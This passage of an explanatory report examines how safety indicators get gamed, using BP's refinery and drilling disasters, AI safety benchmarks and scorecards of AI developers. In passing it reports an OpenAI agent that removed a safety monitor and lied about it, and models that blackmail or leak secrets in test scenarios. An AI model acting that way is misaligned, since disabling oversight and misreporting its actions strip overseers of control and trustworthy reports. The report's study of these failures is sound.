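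Such a sentence is useful only if the assessor is free to publish it. Transluce has that right for requests that OpenAI declines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This helped readers tell a redaction that protected a trade secret from one that weakened the argument. METR proposed in October that developers should also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

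Findings can also lose force if they are published late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, and software researchers commonly give companies 90 days. But the deadline should be fixed at the start, because a company that can extend it indefinitely can effectively block publication.

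If a company refuses to share documents, an evaluator working with its consent can only report the refusal, whereas a court can order the company to produce them and penalise it if it doesn't. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit may reveal records that no embedded evaluator was allowed to see, though probably long after OpenAI has replaced the models involved.

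## How do safety indicators come to replace safety?

A company's safety figures may measure the wrong thing even if an outside assessor confirms that they are accurate. In July 2004, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, reported their "best ever" injury rate, and eight months later the refinery exploded.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid in the tower, but the true level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

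The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) both looked beyond the faulty instruments to how BP managed safety. The panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Both investigations distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP mainly measured personal injuries and took a low injury rate as a sign that explosions were unlikely too.

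The rate was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. BP included deaths in the total, but counted each one the same as a cut that needed stitches.

Other figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other accidental releases at Texas City rose from 399 to 607 a year. The completion rate for corrective actions on process safety fell from 95% to 79%, below the 90% target. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among them. A business plan dated 15 March warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

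According to BP's head of safety for refining, executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This is the clearest evidence that relying on injury rates did harm, since it changed a decision. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety, also relied on them. It focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rarer catastrophes.

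The injury rate was only one of several problems. BP had cut budgets, left equipment in disrepair and put contractors' trailers too close to a dangerous unit. Executives might have refused to spend the money even with better figures. They did have some, but the Baker panel found that BP apparently didn't understand or accept what these indicated about the risk of a major accident.

### Deepwater Horizon

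On 20 April 2010 oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Transocean operated the rig for BP. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) recounts that senior visitors had flown to the rig that day, partly to praise the crew for having no lost-time incidents, meaning injuries that keep someone off work. Shortly before the Texas City explosion, contractors had returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their own injury record.

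The praise may well have been deserved, but a lack of injuries was no evidence about the cement meant to seal the well. The crew had no written procedure for testing the seal and no written criteria for passing it. About six weeks earlier, they had been slow to respond to a kick, an inflow of oil or gas that can precede a blowout. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP investigated the kick only from a geological perspective, to reduce lost drilling time.

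Transocean measured safety mainly by recordable injuries and by a score for how severe incidents could have been. After the disaster it gave itself a score of zero for injuries, but its top managers could still receive safety bonuses because of the severity score. The federal offshore regulator had made BP a finalist for a safety award, and the two companies had won 15 such awards, whose criteria focused on personal safety.

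### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply and inflation rise together, try to control inflation by controlling the money supply, and find that the two no longer move together. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any measure that loses its usefulness once people make it a target.

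Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed a broader version of Goodhart's law in 1976. He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore includes possible harm to the activity itself, as well as the loss of information covered by Goodhart's law. If a school spends the year practising for a test, its scores become less reliable and its pupils may also learn less.

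Texas City only partly fits either law. There is little reason to think injury rates were ever a good guide to explosions, so there may have been no regularity to collapse. BP first chose the wrong measure, and its goals and bonuses then gave managers a reason not to look for a better one.

### Four ways an indicator can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

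Regressional failure occurs because an indicator contains error, so whoever picks the best score partly picks good luck. Suppose an indicator I equals true safety S plus random noise N. If S and N are independent and follow bell curves, S has a mean of μ and N has a mean of zero, then expected safety given the indicator is

E[S | I] = μ + (σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_N²)) × (I − μ)

where σ_S² and σ_N² are the variances of safety and noise. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A refinery that scores 70 when the average is 50 then has an expected safety of 60, so only half of its apparent lead is real. If the noise has three times the variance of safety, only a quarter is real. A company that gives an annual prize to its best-scoring site should therefore expect the winner to do worse next year, even if nothing at the site has changed.

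*Embedded Agency* treats noise in an indicator as the easiest failure to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the indicator is can discount it accordingly, and a higher score is still a good sign. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. If large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can become useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law, in their terms) or harmful (the strong form). For example, most sites might record their injuries with small errors while a few have stopped recording them. A fairly low injury rate would then probably belong to a careful site, but a rate of zero might well belong to one that had stopped recording.

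Extremal failure occurs when somebody pushes an indicator outside the range in which it was informative. A plant with 50 alarms is probably safer than one with none, so a company might use the number of alarms to measure safety. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, far more than they could deal with, and by then more alarms meant less safety. Such failures are harder to anticipate because past data come from the range where the indicator still worked.

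Causal failure occurs when an indicator is correlated with safety but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI model whose longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information. If developers reward length, they get longer answers that are no better. Similarly, competent managers might prevent both falls and explosions, so plants with few falls would also have few explosions. Ordering everyone to hold the handrail would reduce falls, but it wouldn't slow the pipe corrosion that can cause explosions.

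Adversarial failure occurs when someone manipulates the indicator. Volkswagen installed software that recognised official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. Staff at the Texas City refinery did not report all incidents, which the refinery's own business plan listed as a key risk and attributed to "fear of consequences". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial failure from its results because the AI models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but warned that later models might not be. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and lied about it suggests that the warning was justified.

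### Paying for one task out of two

Indicators can also do harm when they are accurate and nobody cheats. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other.

For example, a refinery manager has 40 hours a week to divide between preventing injuries and maintaining pipes. The benefit of each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours are the most useful. A manager who cares equally about both spends 20 hours on each. If the company then adds a bonus that doubles the value of injury prevention to the manager, the manager does best by spending 32 hours on injuries and eight on pipes. The injury rate improves, but the company may not discover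 the neglected pipes for years.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the employer needs both tasks and cannot measure one of them, the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonus. This works only if the employee will put reasonable effort into both tasks anyway. Many safety engineers probably would, since they chose the profession.

Texas City provides some evidence for this. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula included the completion rate for corrective actions on process safety. BP then removed that rate but continued to reward personal safety. Completions fell, and the refinery's process safety manager blamed the change. The timing fits, but this is one site without a comparison group, and budget cuts and several reorganisations happened in the same years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also found that individual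 BP employees' performance plans lacked process safety measures, and that Transocean's bonuses gave such measures too little weight.

### Paperwork about control

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't examine an organisation's work directly, so they examine its system for controlling the work, which consists largely of documents. Organisations learn to produce the documents that auditors want. Some set up a department to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff start doing the work in whatever way is easiest to document. The auditors may then find excellent records without learning whether the organisation actually controls its work.

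The evidence from BP fits this account well. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel was concerned that BP's process safety audits mainly checked whether legally required management systems were in place. BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems delivered the safety it wanted. At Texas City, staff ticked off startup steps they had not completed and marked an outdated procedure as up to date. They also ticked off the safety analysis for the trailers, although nobody had seriously analysed the hazard. All 15 people who died were in or near those trailers.

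Power's argument is broad and hard to disprove, and he doesn't measure how often audits fail in this way. It also applies less to auditors who repeat a control themselves, as the better auditing standards encourage. For example, someone who had walked the 120 feet or so from the vent stack to the nearest trailer would have learned more than the form contained.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left them to decide what compliance required. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, because they display attention to the law whether or not they change how managers treat people. She and her colleagues later found that American judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often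 without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them.

A symbolic structure can still work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making someone responsible for the result did considerably more. Someone therefore has to check each structure's effect separately.

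AI law could develop in the way Edelman describes, particularly where developers write their own safety frameworks. If every large developer has a safety committee, judges may come to treat a committee as proof of care. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, they could decline to do so, but only if someone gave them evidence of what the committee had achieved.

### Two easy ways to reach 100%

Suppose the fictional developer has reviewed 1,960 of its 2,000 versions, or 98%, and its managers will lose their bonuses unless coverage reaches 100%. They could hire more reviewers, but two other options are cheaper.

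The managers could redefine "model version". Suppose 600 of the 2,000 versions are compressed or lightly retrained copies of other models, and these include all 40 unreviewed ones. If the company decides that copies don't count as versions, it has 1,400 versions, all of them reviewed. Coverage rises to 100% without any extra reviews. The managers might have a reasonable technical argument for the new definition, since most copies behave much like the original. But light retraining can remove a model's safeguards, so some of the copies may be the models that most need a review.

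They could also make the reviews shallower. Suppose ten of the 2,000 versions are dangerous, a ten-hour review catches 90% of dangerous versions, and a one-hour review catches 30%. If the unreviewed versions are no more likely to be dangerous than the rest, 98% coverage with ten-hour reviews catches about nine (10 × 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 8.8). Full coverage with one-hour reviews catches three. The indicator rises from 98% to 100%, but the reviewers catch about two-thirds fewer dangerous versions. The company also saves 17,600 hours of reviewers' time.

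The shallow reviews can happen without dishonesty. Reviewers with a long queue and a coverage target will spend less time on each version, as Holmström and Milgrom would predict. Redefinition usually takes a deliberate decision, though the people who make it may believe they are tidying the records.

Planted faults would expose the shallow reviews, because reviewers would catch about 30% of them instead of about 90%, but not the redefinition, because the copies would no longer be in the queue. An assessor could detect the redefinition by counting the distinct files of model weights that the servers ran and comparing the total with the number of versions the company reports. If the company changes its definition, it should publish coverage under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

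### The oil industry's four tiers

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop indicators of process safety. The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and now in its third edition. It covers refineries and petrochemical plants, not drilling rigs, and sorts indicators into four tiers:

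| Tier | Subject | Example | Who defines it | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | A leak that causes a lost-time injury | API | The public |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A smaller leak | API | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A pressure relief valve opens | Each company | The plant |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Overdue inspections | Each company | The plant |

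Tiers 1 and 2 are mostly lagging indicators, since they count harm or leaks that have already occurred. Tiers 3 and 4 are leading indicators, because they measure the condition of the safeguards.

The division is sensible because, as Keim explained in testimony for API, organisations can compare themselves on an indicator only if everyone applies the same precise definition. It is much easier to agree on what counts as a large leak than on what counts as good discipline. But the public mostly learns about leaks after they happen, while the early warnings stay inside the plant. The chairman of the Chemical Safety Board called the standard a positive step but wanted more emphasis on leading indicators.

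The drafting committee also lost its union members. Slides presented by Keim show that three unions, including the United Steelworkers, withdrew in August 2009. That left companies and industry bodies with most of the seats on the committee deciding how to measure the industry's safety.

### Pairing the indicators

Britain's Health and Safety Executive described a method called dual assurance in *Developing Process Safety Indicators* (2006), a guide usually known as HSG254. A company picks out the controls that matter most for preventing a major accident. For each one, it chooses a leading indicator to check that people are operating the control as intended, and a lagging indicator to check that the control is achieving its purpose. For a pipe inspection programme, the leading indicator might be the share of inspections completed on time, and the lagging indicator the number of leaks from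 pipes in the programme.

Pairing helps because the two figures can disagree:

| Inspections on time | Leaks | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | The control may be working, if staff report leaks |
| Yes | Many | Inspectors miss faults, or inspect the wrong pipes |
| No | Few | Good luck, unreported leaks, or damage that has yet to cause a leak |
| No | Many | The control isn't operating |

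A company that had only the leading indicator could not tell the top two rows apart. It also could not easily fool itself with shallow inspections, because the leaks would continue.

For the fictional developer, review coverage is the leading indicator. The developer could pair it with the number of dangerous capabilities that staff or users discover in versions that already passed review. If coverage is 100% and people find five such capabilities in a year, the reviews are too weak. If they find none, the reviews may be good, or perhaps nobody looked. Leaks are usually easier to notice than hidden capabilities, so pairing indicators is likely to work less well for AI models than for pipes.

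Texas City had both indicators in a pair. Fewer corrective actions were being completed on time and leaks were rising, which would have put it in the bottom row. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that BP tracked the leaks but did not manage them. BP also combined figures from different refineries as they moved up the company, so senior managers no longer saw separate results for Texas City. Better indicators would not have helped executives who never received them or didn't act on them.

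### Do leading indicators predict major accidents?

The idea behind the tiers is that small failures come before large ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, suggests that if minor events become more frequent, a serious one may be imminent. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Major accidents are too rare to provide a good test of whether leading indicators predict them. Suppose 100 refineries have one major accident a year between them, and the 50 with the worse indicators are twice as accident-prone as the others. After ten years, the worse half would have had about seven of the ten accidents. But if the indicators were worthless, that half would still have at least seven accidents about 17% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 50 accidents, or about 50 years of data, for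 an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers therefore usually test indicators against smaller events. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet, 2011) found that Norwegian offshore installations where workers gave worse answers to a safety survey tended to have more leaks. Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Both results are encouraging, but the first study measured leaks rather than explosions, and most deaths in mines come from accidents that kill one person. Workshop materials in *Process Safety Metrics*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, teach companies to test the "leading value" of their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators, but a single company has even fewer major accidents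 to test them against.

The investigation of the Texas City refinery explosion found that, in the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. The vent stack had released flammable material eight times, and BP had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. An indicator that counted either event would have given years of warning. But investigators examine plants that exploded, so they can't judge how good that warning was without also knowing how many refineries had similar startups and never exploded.

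Chemical plants seem to have become safer. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports the Board's view that they have made significant advances since 2005. Companies also moved trailers further from danger and adopted a standard on worker fatigue in that period, so it is hard to tell how much safety indicators contributed.

Leading indicators can be gamed too, probably more so than counts of large leaks. A manager who needs more corrective actions completed can start with the easy ones, or mark an action complete when someone has ordered the part. A manager with too many overdue inspections can extend their deadlines. Because companies define their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators and needn't publish them, outsiders would seldom notice. On Tier 3 indicators, a plant that encourages staff to report every close call will look worse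 than one where they keep quiet, so a sudden fall in reports should worry managers at least as much as a rise.

### Is a poor measure better than none?

Defenders of imperfect indicators have a strong practical argument, because nobody can observe safety directly. Peter Wilkinson, who helped design Australia's offshore safety regulator, said in ISHN's *Experts push for safety performance indicators for offshore drilling* that people have to infer safety from a "surrogate indicator". Managers who refuse to use one will still have exact figures for cost and production, and will tend to give those figures more weight. BP's experience also suggests that measurement can work, since the Baker panel credited the company with a significant improvement in personal safety. On this view, BP should have measured process safety as energetically.

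The argument against using a poor measure is that it may stop people from looking at better evidence. If BP's executives had never seen an injury rate, they would still have known about three deaths at Texas City in 2004 and the fire there that caused $30 million in damage, and they might have intervened. For that decision, the injury rate was worse than having no measure, even though it was useful for preventing falls.

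The defenders are right in general, provided that nobody uses a good figure to dismiss a warning from somewhere else. At the fictional developer, the board should respond to full coverage by asking how long the reviews take and what they have found. If a reviewer warns that the team is missing dangerous capabilities, a manager shouldn't be able to answer by citing the coverage figure. People whose bonuses depend on an indicator also shouldn't control its definition.

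Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning for a fixed salary applies to every measured task, including production, so a developer that removes safety indicators from bonuses altogether would also need to weaken the reward for speed. If it drops the reward for reviews but still pays managers for releasing models on schedule, they will have even more reason to skip the reviews.

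## Do current measures of AI developers track safety?

Outsiders rarely see the indicators that a developer ties to its managers' bonuses. They judge the company by its models' scores on safety benchmarks, by grades from independent groups, and sometimes by how many people or chips it devotes to safety. Any of these could mislead them, as the injury rate at Texas City misled BP.

### Benchmarks that rise with general ability

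A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the best-known case that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they are right, a company that trains a bigger model can advertise better safety scores without having done any work on safety. They tested the idea in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
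2. They calculated the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This became each model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. If no models are tied, it is

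ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

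| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
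| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers | −81% to −88% |

They concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mainly tracked capability. Scores on tests of ethical knowledge tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior often didn't.

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but a measure of calibration can mostly track accuracy itself, depending on the formula. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for inaccuracy. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model answers 95% correctly but always says it is 80% confident. It gets a much better score,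 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07, despite being worse calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure without the inaccuracy penalty.

The "around half" figure depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use them in experiments on supervising very capable models. A hard science exam unsurprisingly measures ability, but companies do mistake capability measures for safety measures in practice. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had reported results on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although that part has a 76.8% correlation with capability and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

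### What later studies found

Most of the later studies tested how models behave and found little connection between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose harmful actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. In the biology tests of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, compared models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

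These results fit Ren and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but they count against the cruder claim that safety benchmarks measure only capabilities.

A newer problem is that safety benchmarks give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The three benchmarks that most models completed ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, where models label records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe, it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour, labelling 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

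AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. A developer could therefore lose points by making its model better at finishing tasks, which is the reverse of safetywashing.

R-Judge has a stranger flaw. Its main score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is

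2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results. The scoring rule also affects whether R-Judge seems to measure capability. Wang and colleagues found that its correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when they scored each model on both safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when they scored it only on the safe ones.

They also give a good reason to distrust small studies, including their own early results. With seven models, the R-Judge measure of recognising harmless behaviour and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. In a sample of 21 models, more capable models seemed more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The relationship was much weaker with 40 models, although even that change might be due to chance.

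### Does the correlation matter?

Benchmark scores can correlate closely with capability and still measure something that matters for safety. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it is bigger. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but add that these systems can also do more harm when people misuse them, so total risk may still rise.

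The correlation between safety scores and capability matters especially to someone judging whether the developer took care. If every bigger model scores higher, a high score shows that the company could afford a bigger model. One solution is to compare a model's safety score with the score predicted from its capability. Suppose earlier models typically had a safety score of 40 + 5C, where C is the capability score. A company replaces a model with C = 4 and a safety score of 60 with one that has C = 8 and a safety score of 83. It could advertise a gain of 23 points, but 20 of them would be expected from capability alone. Only the other three could be evidence of safety work, and they might be noise.

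After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the company that built a model accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. These figures are rough because each company contributed only a few models and the capability measure was crude. But they suggest that safety scores can reflect a company's choices, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use them as evidence.

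### From a score to a risk

A behavioural benchmark unrelated to capability can still be a poor measure of risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known problems with predetermined prompts. It also found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, so a rude answer and a recipe for a weapon each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those justify the distinction properly.

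Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that involve the topic:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The two topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of a sample of real conversations. Yu and colleagues' formula, which multiplies a topic's failure rate by its share of conversations, gives about one failure per 100,000 conversations for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (Two of the four results they print, including the one for sexual content, don't follow from their formula, so the figures here are recalculated.) The estimated frequencies therefore differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates look fairly similar.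 The estimate doesn't account for severity, and one failure on self-harm could matter more than hundreds on sexual content. It also assumes that everyone who raises a topic makes a harmful request, which is clearly too pessimistic.

### Grading the safety frameworks

Scorecards are meant to judge the company as well as its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' published safety frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and others reviewed the scores.

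Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision any competitor had for each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Anthropic's score is for the version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

The main limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they graded what companies wrote rather than what companies did. They mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also graded whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company that sets a danger threshold far too high can still get credit for having one.

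A company could raise its score substantially by editing the document. Suppose it scores 18% overall and 20% on governance. If it copied its competitors' best governance provisions, its governance score would rise to 75%. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, so the overall score would rise by almost 14 points to about 32%, just behind OpenAI. A good lawyer could probably make these edits in a week. Some of the copied provisions might later do some good, for example if a risk committee that exists only on paper eventually starts meeting, but the score would rise as soon as the company published the document.

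SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and there is no sign that they deliberately favoured G42. But people who know the criteria tend to write documents that satisfy them, so part of G42's lead over larger companies may reflect SaferAI's help with writing the framework.

One very useful feature of the assessment is that it scores vague promises lower than firm ones. This works against the incentive California's law gives companies to write vague frameworks, though companies probably worry less about a public grade than about a fine.

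### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public data and information from the companies. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade in any area was a B+ for information sharing. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

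The index can show some changes that a benchmark would miss. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

The easiest way to improve a grade is probably to supply more information. The institute sends each company a survey, and NDTV reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it. The three companies that failed are among these four. They may well be less careful than the others, but reviewers will also find fewer reasons to credit a company they know less about. Information sharing has ten of the 37 indicators, more than any other area. A company could get a better grade by answering the survey fully and publishing its existing policies, without changing how it trains or releases a model.

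Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open-weight models, which is partly fair because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But this lack of monitoring also makes the model less safe. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse techniques that make open-weight models forget harmful knowledge. A developer may therefore deserve a lower grade even if it can do little about these weaknesses.

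The institute is also an advocate. In 2023 it organised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Someone who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is remote would grade existential safety less harshly, or perhaps not at all. The grades for individual areas are therefore more useful than the overall grade, because readers can ignore the areas they think unimportant.

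### Transparency and the White House commitments

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

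This index isn't meant to measure safety and shouldn't be used to, because a company that discloses a weak practice can earn the same point as one that discloses a strong one. IBM's lead shows that a company can disclose far more than most frontier developers do, but it doesn't show that IBM's models are safer.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, comparing each commitment with what the company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

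Those zeros are hard to interpret because companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, while one with mediocre security could score well by describing it in detail. OpenAI's high score of 83% doesn't reflect the history of its compute pledge, which wasn't among the White House commitments, so a reader who took the score as a general measure of how well OpenAI keeps its promises would be misled.

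| Scorecard | Main evidence | Highest and lowest result | How to score higher without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2025 | Published safety frameworks | 34% and 8% | Copy competitors' best provisions |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Public data and a survey | C+ and F | Answer the survey and publish existing policies |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosures | 95 and 14 out of 100 | Disclose more, including weak practices |
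| White House commitments, 2025 | Public disclosures about eight promises | Top score 83%; average just over 50% | Describe existing practices in more detail |

Scorecards sometimes rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues note that on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. They seem right to attribute this to AI Lab Watch grading safety research and other practices as well as frameworks. A company could therefore cite whichever scorecard rates it higher, much as it could choose among benchmarks.

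All four depend heavily on documents and disclosures, and the companies may not know much more than these show. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has found that few organisations check whether their documented controls correspond to real outcomes. If a developer has never measured whether its release reviews catch dangerous models, a survey can't reveal whether they do. Scorers could still request that measurement and give a zero to developers that don't have it. Developers would find this requirement harder to satisfy by editing a document, especially if an outsider had to confirm the result.

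### Counting staff, papers and compute

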